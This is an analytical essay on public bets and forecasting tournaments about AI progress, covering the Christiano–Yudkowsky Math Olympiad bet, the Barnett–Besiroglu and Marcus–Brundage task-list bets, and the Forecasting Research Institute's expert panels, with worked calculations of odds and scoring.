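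The systems were further from winning the bet than their one-point shortfall suggests. They needed a fifth complete solution, because without partial credit an AI can score only multiples of seven. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

By then, the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was trading at about 69%. It would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Over the next year, its price ranged from 45% to 85%. Some of the uncertainty was about the rules, and one trader noticed that the market's price differed from those of other markets on the same contest. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Christiano posted a long list of terms on which he would concede or claim victory.

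| Issue | Grand Challenge proposal | Christiano's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | Someone must have built the AI before the 2025 contest |
| Papers | A new contest | The 2025 paper only |
| Release | Open-source before the first day | Not required |
| Proofs | Lean | Any formal language, or ordinary prose |
| Time | 4.5 hours per session | The same |
| Grading | Lean's proof checker | The company's own marking, if defensible |

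The deadline caused the most confusion. Yudkowsky had forecast that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano had forecast a gold by an AI built before the contest. An AI finished in October that solved July's problems would satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. A trader on the Manifold market asked what would happen if either man said in December that the ability existed but that the systems demonstrated might have already seen the problems. Christiano said he would have given the looser version a 10% chance. He added that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on it, then "we just weren't predicting the same event".

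Yudkowsky's original idea was to test an AI on old problems that its developers had kept out of its training data. On the Manifold market, one trader proposed giving OpenAI's o3-mini the 2024 paper and resolving the market at once if it got gold. Eric Neyman, another trader, replied that the market should resolve no if o3-mini got gold on the 2024 paper but no AI built before the 2025 contest got gold on the 2025 paper, because the AI had to exist before the contest it won. Christiano agreed that only the 2025 contest counted. He thought a version that allowed any past paper at any time would have been far more likely to resolve yes.

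He also had to define "built before the IMO". The software had to be written, the computers had to exist, and someone had to have chosen which system to enter. Without the last condition, a company could run a hundred versions and report the best. If each had an independent 5% chance of gold, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano wanted the open-source rule. Yudkowsky called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because an ability can exist whether or not its owner publishes the code. Christiano allowed people to translate a problem into Lean if the translation wouldn't help a human contestant, but he required the AI to find any answer that the problem asked for. That requirement could easily have caused a dispute in 2024, because the Lean statement that AlphaProof proved for problem 6 contained the answer, 2, and some readers assumed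 that people had supplied it. Gowers explained that the program had generated several hundred guesses and eliminated the wrong ones.

Somebody also had to enforce the time limit. A trader on the Manifold market pointed out that without one, a program that lists every theorem of standard mathematics would eventually solve every problem. If a company didn't disclose its program's running time and the design seemed to benefit from heavy computation, Christiano would assume that the program had exceeded the limit.

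Christiano had an interest in rejecting a doubtful gold, so if he accepted one, his judgement would be fairly trustworthy. This offsets a grading rule that looks lax because a company would be marking its own AI. The market's rule was less balanced because either man's acknowledgement was enough, so Yudkowsky could in principle have settled it in his own favour.

### Gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026

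On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in prose, without tools or internet access, in two sessions of 4.5 hours. Three former IMO medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI and agreed on the result. Scientific American reported that the model's 35 points were the minimum for gold, and that 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher.

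Two days later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model, also in prose and within the time limit. IMO coordinators marked the model's solutions by the criteria they use for students, but didn't check the system that produced them. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted that only Google had officially entered. That difference didn't matter under Christiano's terms. He confirmed the outcome, and the market resolved yes.

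Two other questions about the same contest came out differently, though the three titles gave little reason to expect that. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no because neither company had released its model. On the betting site Polymarket, *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* relied on the Grand Challenge and a separate $5 million award, the AIMO Prize, to show that an AI had won. The AIMO Prize goes only to a model that enters a competition the prize's organizers have approved. A "yes" share that would pay a dollar last traded at about a tenth of a cent.

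A year later, AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported perfect scores by models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organizers for marking. An American investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four other models, and all of them scored the full 42 points, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants.

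### How much the 2025 gold showed

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal depended on an unusual set of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five problems that the AIs solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and gave a 50 to the one they didn't solve. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two others had a problem rated 50.

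AI could already solve problems as hard as the five that earned gold in 2025. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Any system whose difficulty limit was between 25 and just under 50 would have scored the same 35 points. On a more typical paper, a system that could solve only the easy and medium problems would have scored 28, which wins gold in some years and silver in others. Medals can be a misleading measure of progress, since AlphaProof won silver in 2024 but solved a harder problem than any the 2025 models solved for gold.

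The cutoff partly corrects for this, since it rose from 29 points to 35 when the exam got easier. But it reflects what is easy for people, and different things are hard for AI. Problem 1, which Chen rated 5, depends on one geometric insight. No publicly available model solved it in tests by MathArena, a site that evaluates AI on mathematics contests, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 in one of four attempts. The experimental models solved Problem 1 with paragraphs of algebra. This difference between people and AI also slightly weakens Epoch AI's argument, which uses ratings of human difficulty to judge what was new for a machine.

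Epoch AI credits the 2025 models with greater reliability. Each had one submission and made no logical error in five proofs that software could not check automatically. A system that solves each such problem 80% of the time, independently, would solve all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 95% per problem, the chance is 77%. So a modest gain in reliability could have decided the medal without any new kind of mathematical ability. The conditions were also much stricter than in 2024, when people translated the problems and the systems ran for days.

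The general-purpose method may have been more informative than the score. Christiano had expected any gold would probably come from a traditional theorem prover in a lucky year. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, was most impressed that OpenAI had used general techniques and a model not built for the Olympiad. The criteria treated a gold from either kind of system the same, although one from a general model is better evidence about AI outside mathematics.

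Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Willison quotes, warned in July 2025 against reading too much into the result. He pointed out that good research takes months or years, while contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem. He listed obstacles to AI doing such research by itself, including long-term planning and a lack of training data, but said that some or all of them might soon be solved.

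Even if Epoch AI is right about the mathematics, the bet worked as a forecasting question, because the two men had given different probabilities for the same contest and agreed on the outcome. Yudkowsky earned his bit, but his Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's of 0.85 were both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. The question also distinguished between other forecasters, including a commenter on Christiano's post who had said 30% and the participants in a forecasting tournament that asked about the same milestone.

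Christiano had doubled his estimate within days just by looking at old papers. He attributed this to having overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew. He also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

Christiano had also foreseen part of Epoch AI's objection. In 2022 he wrote that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind less, and he gave a separate forecast of 4% that an AI would solve that problem. To avoid disputes over which problem was hardest, he chose problem 6, or problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024 problem 3 counted, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither gold-level model solved it. The event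 Christiano had put at 4% therefore did not happen, which gave him a Brier score of 0.0016. The forecast earned him no credit against Yudkowsky, who never gave a number for it.

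## Two bets on lists of tasks

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet depended on a single contest, which in 2025 had an unusual set of problems. Bettors can reduce the role of luck by listing several milestones and agreeing on a pass count, the number AI must reach. In 2022 two sceptics about fast AI progress bet that AI would reach at most one of seven, and both had conceded by the end of 2023. In 2024 an optimist bet that AI would manage at least eight of ten by the end of 2027. With a year to go he looks likely to lose, even though AI has improved very quickly.

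### Seven events by 2026 or 2030

In April 2022 somebody posted a warning on the forum LessWrong that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these events would occur:

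- an AI scores over 80% on every subject in the MMLU benchmark;
- a lab trains one model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices;
- an AI scores over 90% on the MATH benchmark without a calculator;
- an AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in the APPS benchmark on its first attempt;
- an AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on roughly Christiano's terms;
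- a robot reliably washes dishes in an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, in less than 120% of the time a person takes;
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Takers could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at 3 to 1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the later one.

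Barnett and Besiroglu wrote detailed criteria for each event. To settle a dispute about the $1 billion training run, the taker would name a model, and the two sides would estimate how many operations its training used. They would price those operations at the lowest current rate from Google, Microsoft or Amazon. If the training had ended more than two years earlier, they would correct for the falling price of computing, using either a credible estimate or 30% a year, "whichever is more favorable to the counterparty". All amounts were in 2022 dollars, adjusted by the US consumer price index.

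The item's other threshold, 10³⁰ operations, was too high to matter. At an illustrative $3 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $1 billion buys about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A training run would therefore reach the $1 billion threshold long before the other, which is about 2,000 times higher than that. The wording also left room for argument. When the British government announced a £900 million supercomputer in March 2023, a commenter suggested that Barnett might be about to lose. Barnett replied that the item referred to the cost of a single training run, not the cost of the machine.

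A video of the dishwashing robot was "not admissible" unless it gave the malfunction rate and let viewers work out how long the robot took to wash at least ten dishes. The robot had to keep its error rate below 1%, and an error was anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish in an ordinary setting. Its makers were not allowed to program its movements in advance for a known arrangement of dishes. The figure for human speed came from a time study in a blog post. If the bettors still disagreed, they would email the first author of the paper or video to ask whether the system met the conditions.

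These rules would exclude a typical promotional video. But one reader pointed out that a machine too big for most kitchens, full of vibrating trays and foam padding, might satisfy them without any intelligence. The reader also raised the opposite possibility, that good engineers might be able to build the robot but never bother.

### How a low pass count adds up

Each of the seven events sounded hard in 2022, but the takers needed only two. Suppose that each had a 25% chance of happening by the deadline and that they were independent. The chance of at least two is then

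1 − 0.75⁷ − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.56.

So a person who thought every item on the list unlikely could still have expected to profit from the even-odds bet. For the 2030 version, which needed a 75% chance, about 34% per item would have been enough if the items were independent. But they are correlated, like the conditions in the Metaculus questions. If each item had a 25% chance and all seven happened together or not at all, the chance of at least two would be only 25%.

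Barnett and Besiroglu had also set several thresholds too low. In June 2022 Google's Minerva model scored just over 50% on MATH, up from the usually quoted previous best of 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many needed only routine calculation. He also learned that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so it was a poor guide to what larger models could do. He revised his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Those are the break-even probabilities, at which neither side would gain on average.

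Barnett later reviewed the list and judged nearly every item a mistake. For MMLU, he had thought that guessing would score 20%, but with four options it scores 25%. This matters less than he suggested, because an AI that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80%. One commenter noted that the average human rater scores about 35%. Barnett's stronger point was that scores were already rising fast enough to pass 90% within a few years. The computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, and seven more doublings, or a factor of 128, would have carried it past the bet's threshold before 2026. On APPS, DeepMind's researchers had shown that wrong programs could pass all the tests. Most people drive more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so a car could reach that standard without driving better than a person.

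Barnett still thought he had been right about the robot, but he could have avoided most of these errors by spending perhaps a day reading the test questions and extending the existing trends by a few years.

### Conceding before the deadline

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. By March, nobody had shown that any of the seven events had occurred. GPT-4 averaged 86% on MMLU, but the bet required over 80% on each of the 57 subjects, and OpenAI had not published the score for each subject. Barnett expected to lose eventually and did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

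The strict criteria might have made the bet hard to settle at the deadline. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, which depends on the events regardless of the concessions, still gave the two men an 8% chance. By the end of that year AI had won Olympiad gold, and OpenAI's o1 model had scored about 95% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. Those two results matched items on the list, but the criteria excluded any result from a model whose training data included test problems, and readers of the original offer disagreed about whether MATH had leaked into training data. The MMLU item might not have settled the bet either, because some subjects contain so many wrong answer keys that even a perfect expert could score below 80%. Barnett had also foreseen that he could win on a technicality if researchers stopped publishing scores on the benchmarks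 he had chosen.

Losing the bet led Barnett to move his median date for an AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. A reader argued that he should now accept the original warning of danger between 2025 and 2029, since he had lost the bet meant to test it. Barnett replied that good software might take decades to change the world because of regulation, wars and other delays. In Allan Dafoe's terms, Barnett thought the seven events were likely whether or not AI was about to become dangerous, which made them a poor indicator of danger.

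### Odds that don't separate the two sides

Several readers had objected at the start that the bet did not contradict the post it answered. The post put the chance of danger at 30%, but someone taking the 2030 version of the bet had to be more than 75% sure that two events would happen in order to profit. Barnett replied that the events fell far short of general AI, so anyone who gave danger a 30% chance should give the listed events a much higher one.

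How much higher depends on what happens if AI doesn't become dangerous. Suppose that danger has a 30% chance and would certainly bring at least two of the events with it, and let *x* be the chance of two events without danger. The overall chance is then 0.3 + 0.7*x*. The 2030 bet is worth taking only if this exceeds 75%, which requires *x* to be above 64%, so a person could fully accept the warning and still sensibly refuse the bet. Barnett's answer is more convincing for the 2026 version, because at even odds *x* need only be above 29%. This calculation slightly favors him, because part of the 30% covered the years after 2026.

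According to the warning, there was also reason to doubt that danger would bring the physical items. A dangerous AI might be an extraordinary software engineer but understand the physical world no better than existing systems, in which case robots and cars needn't improve. Barnett and Besiroglu found it hard to believe that AI could be close to general intelligence and still unable to wash dishes. In November 2026, after an AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the AI researcher Yann LeCun similarly complained that there were still no cars that drive themselves everywhere and no robots that come close to matching an eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). This shows that AI can have great mathematical ability without much physical skill, which supports the warning on this point.

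The 2030 odds were a poor guide to what Barnett expected. When he took the bet, he said he had a more than 50% chance of losing it, but he accepted because he needed only a 25% chance of winning. He and Helm-Burger could therefore agree that two events were more likely than not and still bet against each other.

A bet can separate someone who gives danger a 30% chance from someone who gives it 10% only if its price lies between those figures. At 20%, the sceptic would stake $4 for every $1 from the other side, and the bet would be on events much closer to danger than a benchmark score is. Barnett invited critics to suggest something better and said that good concrete bets about AI timelines were "really damn hard" to write.

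### Betting on catastrophe

Bets on events closer to danger raise a problem that Yudkowsky had already faced with Christiano. Someone who wins a bet on catastrophe may be dead or living in a world where money no longer matters. Even without a catastrophe, the terms were poor for a pessimist. Setting aside $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500 would return about 3.7% a year if the win were certain, and commenters expected an index fund to do better.

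The usual repair is for the sceptic to pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky upfront in a bet on the end of the world, and Yudkowsky pays Caplan back a larger sum if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. The arrangement works like a loan that the borrower repays only if civilization survives. If the sceptic pays *X* now and gets *Y* after *T* years, and both sides could otherwise earn interest at a rate *r*, the break-even probability of catastrophe *p* satisfies

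(1 − *p*)*Y* = *X*(1 + *r*)^*T*.

With $1,000 now, $2,000 in eight years and interest at 4%, *p* is about 32%. A pessimist who thinks the risk is higher expects to gain by taking the $1,000, and a sceptic who thinks it is lower expects to gain by paying it. Paying the pessimist first also solves the problem of forecasts that can be scored only if the world survives, because the pessimist benefits before anyone knows the outcome.

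The sceptic has to trust the borrower to pay years later, though, and a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has little reason to accept. Barnett and Besiroglu offered people who disliked long waits a series of two-year contracts that would run until the deadline. They didn't think catastrophe was much of an obstacle to their bet, because they expected AI to reach benchmark scores well before it could take over the world. One person who was willing to bet agreed, and said the aim was to show that they took their beliefs seriously.

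### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a longer and much harder list of ten tasks. They wrote in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence in AI.

Some of the list dates from June 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes five tasks that Marcus compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would have won if AI could do three of them, but he didn't respond. Four of the five are in the newer bet. Marcus and Brundage dropped the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the outcome to depend on robot hardware.

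The table gives the ten tasks, with the words that matter most in each and a rough assessment for December 2026.

| Task | Key wording | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | "know when to laugh" | Untested on the bet's terms |
| Understand a new novel | "going beyond the literal text" | Perhaps passed by the end of 2025 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | "engaging", "without obvious hallucinations" | Depends partly on taste |
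| Learn almost any new video game | "within a few minutes or hours" | Doubtful |
| Write legal briefs | "without hallucinating any cases" | Depends on the sample size |
| Write over 10,000 lines of code for a non-expert | "bug-free" | Very hard if read literally |
| Write books | "Pulitzer-caliber" | Unlikely so far |
| Write screenplays | "Oscar-caliber" | Unlikely so far |
| Make scientific discoveries | "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" | Arguable, if mathematics counts |
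| Turn published proofs into computer-checkable form | "arbitrary proofs" | Probably within reach |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must come with "little or no human involvement".

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet with "broad discretion". The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide. They must decide whether each task is technically feasible by the end of 2027 at modest cost, which the terms suggest is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. AI doesn't fail a task just because nobody has attempted it. This avoids the problem with the Metaculus questions, which stay open because nobody is holding the tests. However, $1 million is 500 times what Marcus stands to pay, so nobody is likely to spend it to settle the bet, and the judges may have to estimate what a system could have done.

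The tasks should also "not be performed by 10 completely separate systems", although some tailoring is allowed. The rule doesn't specify whether five systems would be too many, or whether ten products built on the same model count as separate. Marcus used a stricter test when he forecast that no *single* system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, so that forecast could be correct even if he loses the bet.

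### What 10 to 1 says about each side

If AI achieves eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it achieves fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage breaks even when

2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%.

If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need about an 89% chance for Brundage to reach that figure. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning in early January 2025, based on 54 forecasters. With that chance, he would lose over $16,000 on average.

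These odds separate the two sides far better than Barnett's did, but they are evidence only of what Brundage believes. Marcus profits on average if his chance of winning is above 9%, and the terms include a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

Both men also pledged to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner only chooses where all $22,000 goes. This weakens the inference about Brundage too. If he would have given $20,000 to charity anyway and saw no value in Marcus's choice, his break-even probability would still be 91%. If he thought Marcus's charity did half as much good as his own, it would fall to 82%. Still, his confidence seems to have been real, since according to Taylor he expected in 2025 that there would be "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

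### The tasks that somebody could check

Marcus's tally for 2025, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, was that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". Taylor agreed that none had solved more than four but thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. By September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero". Marcus has a stake in that verdict, and it is fair only if he was counting tasks that somebody has demonstrated, whereas the bet's standard is whether the tasks are feasible.

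Turning published proofs into a form that software can check is the best defined of the ten tasks, largely because of an amendment. The original wording covered "arbitrary" proofs, which nobody could test, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the challenge. Marcus and Brundage amended it after Litt discussed it with Davis. AI must now succeed on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that formal libraries already contain, or that AI can reach from those libraries by reading at most *N* additional pages, with *N* to be announced.

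A system that succeeds on 95% of papers, independently, would get all twenty right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and it would need a rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance. Published proofs sometimes contain errors, and no system can formalize an incorrect proof as written, so the judges will need a rule for those cases. Somebody also has to confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the paper's theorem, because the proof checker can't do that.

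Even so, recent results suggest that AI is close. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof ran to 17.4 million lines, and Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude has since helped cut it to 76,000. A system that can handle a proof on that scale can very likely translate most ordinary papers into Lean, although translating somebody else's proof is different from writing a new one, where the writer can choose the route. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether it can translate 20 in a row.

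Litt's forecasts also turned out too cautious. In March 2025 he bet Besiroglu, who by then was the optimist, that within five years AI wouldn't be able to write number theory papers good enough for a top journal at $100,000 or less per paper. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded.

The other checkable tasks don't specify a sample or a pass rate. Anyone with a legal database can check whether the cases in a brief exist, but "without hallucinating any cases" could apply to one brief or a thousand. Marcus argues that AI still makes things up in ways that people usually don't. If a system invents a case in one brief out of 100, it would pass a ten-brief test 90% of the time and a 200-brief test 13% of the time.

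"Bug-free" code is harder still, because testing can reveal bugs but rarely prove there are none. Human programmers seldom write 10,000 lines without a mistake either. Claude's large share of Anthropic's code shows how useful AI code is, but not how many bugs it contains. A sensible panel would probably compare AI with good professional programmers, although the wording sets a higher standard.

Learning a new video game could be AI's weakest point among the tasks that ordinary adults can do. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July that uses a complex board game, and found that AI struggled to learn from experience. The bet requires the same kind of learning on "almost any" new video game, though the test used a board game and models have improved since July.

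### The tasks that rest on taste

The judges have to decide how good the writing is in the books and screenplays. Zvi Mowshowitz's November review describes AIs as still "remarkably bad" at writing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* explains why literary prizes don't offer a more objective test. Detection software classified the winners of two short-story prizes in 2026 as AI-generated. In one case the organizers are investigating, and the author's agency maintains that the work is his own. The essay argues that if AI did write such stories, the awards show that the prize judges have poor taste, not that the AI's writing is great. Someone on Brundage's side could reply that "prize-caliber" means able to win a prize. More facts about the stories wouldn't settle that disagreement, and a detector can't measure how much a person contributed.

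Judging the discovery task involves both taste and questions of definition. The Riemann proof is probably as important as many Nobel-winning discoveries, but it is mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, and a mathematician worked on it with Claude. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics is science and how much help is "little". Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, suggests how he might argue when he writes of an earlier set of results that the system could be a step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean with no generality outside mathematics.

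Brundage wins if AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must succeed at all the others, including the scientific discoveries and the bug-free code. If each of those eight has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is 43% (0.9⁸). Even if they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 90%, slightly below Brundage's break-even point. The 10 to 1 odds therefore look like a mistake unless AI's writing gets much better in 2027 or the judges are generous about it.

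If Brundage lost the bet, that would not be strong evidence that AI lacked general intelligence. One reader pointed out that hardly any people can write a Pulitzer-winning book or make a Nobel-winning discovery, so an AI as capable as most professionals could fail the list. Some of Marcus and Brundage's tasks might remain out of reach until well after AI became general, whereas AI could complete Barnett and Besiroglu's well before then.

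### Fixed thresholds or judges

A fixed threshold lets outsiders check the result, but it also preserves its author's mistakes. Barnett couldn't raise the MMLU threshold once he understood the test, and he regretted writing the cost clause in 2022 dollars. A threshold can also fail to capture what the bet is about. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus), defines a crash as at least two of three figures falling below set levels: OpenAI's annual revenue, Anthropic's annual revenue and Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. Anybody can look those up, but a collapse in AI companies' share prices wouldn't count as a crash if their revenue held steady.

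Judges can correct for a badly worded task, which matters more for Marcus and Brundage's list than it did for Barnett's. If the judges had no discretion, one invented legal case or one bug might decide a bet about general intelligence. But the choice of judges could matter more than the state of AI. A novelist and a programmer might read "Pulitzer-caliber" very differently, and the published terms don't name any judges. Each man can veto a judge he expects to rule against him, which should keep out extreme views but could also leave them without a panel. Choosing the judges now would be easier than in 2028, when both will have a clearer idea of which tasks are close.

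Discretion also works better when the judges answer a narrow question about a fixed sample. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* follows a $1,000 bet in which three pre-agreed judges will read the top 20 AI papers from December 2026. They will decide whether an AI agent did the research for each paper after receiving a single high-level goal. The fixed sample prevents the judges from choosing evidence to suit a conclusion, though they still have to use judgement.

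Marcus and Brundage could do the same for the screenplays. Experienced script readers would rank ten scripts by AI and ten by Oscar-nominated writers without being told which were which, and AI would pass if its scripts ranked as high on average as the human ones. The human scripts would have to be unproduced, because the readers would recognize any film that had already come out.

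## Two expert panels with questions out to 2030 and beyond

Marcus and Brundage should know in 2028 who won their bet. Disagreements about AI in 2050 or 2100 are harder to settle, because people need to decide whom to believe long before then. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, has tried to get around this in two large studies by asking the same people about milestones a few years away and outcomes decades away. If the people who forecast the near milestones well tend to agree about the distant outcomes, their shared view deserves extra weight. In the first study they didn't agree, at least about catastrophic risks.

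### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Over four months in 2022, they made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers. The institute rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

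The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions. "Domain experts" are participants who specialized in the question's subject.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
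| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is close to the 8% Christiano had settled on a few months earlier. All four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four. If they were independent, the experts would have given the combination about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better. On the Olympiad alone, the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'.

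Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show.

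### How the institute measures accuracy

Raw Brier scores are hard to compare across questions, because some are harder than others. They also don't apply to forecasts of a quantity, such as the price of hydrogen. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute deals with this in its second study, using methods similar to those in its other work.

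For quantities, forecasters give percentiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile, for instance, is a value that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. If *x* is the forecast for percentile *q* and *y* is the outcome, the penalty is

*q*(*y* − *x*) if *y* is at least *x*, and (1 − *q*)(*x* − *y*) if *y* is less than *x*.

Suppose someone's 25th percentile for the price of hydrogen is $4. They lose 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 points if the price is $6, but 0.75 × 2 = 1.50 points if it is $2. Because of this uneven penalty, forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they really believe, as with the Brier score for probabilities. To put different questions on one scale, the institute subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation. It often caps extreme values first, so that a few very bad forecasts don't distort the scale.

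In the tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

A scale like this compares people with each other, so it hides mistakes that everybody made. On the Olympiad question, a superforecaster who gave the group's forecast of 2.3% would have a Brier score of 0.95, and an expert who gave 8.6% would score 0.84. Both scores are very poor, but the expert would still look good next to the superforecaster.

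The institute therefore also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but no such evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

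This result reflects badly on the forecasters, but perhaps less than it seems to. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. If twenty independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% every time has a better expected score than an algorithm that says 0%. But there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the events happens, in which case the algorithm gets a perfect score. A few years of questions about rare events can easily make such an algorithm look more accurate than it is.

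### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The more accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the others. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

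A popular proposal depends on a link of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to learn how much weight different kinds of forecasters deserve on longer horizons. It cites an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. If that pattern holds, a policymaker has some reason to listen to the researchers about next year's benchmarks, but the tournament gives no reason to extend this to their views on extinction.

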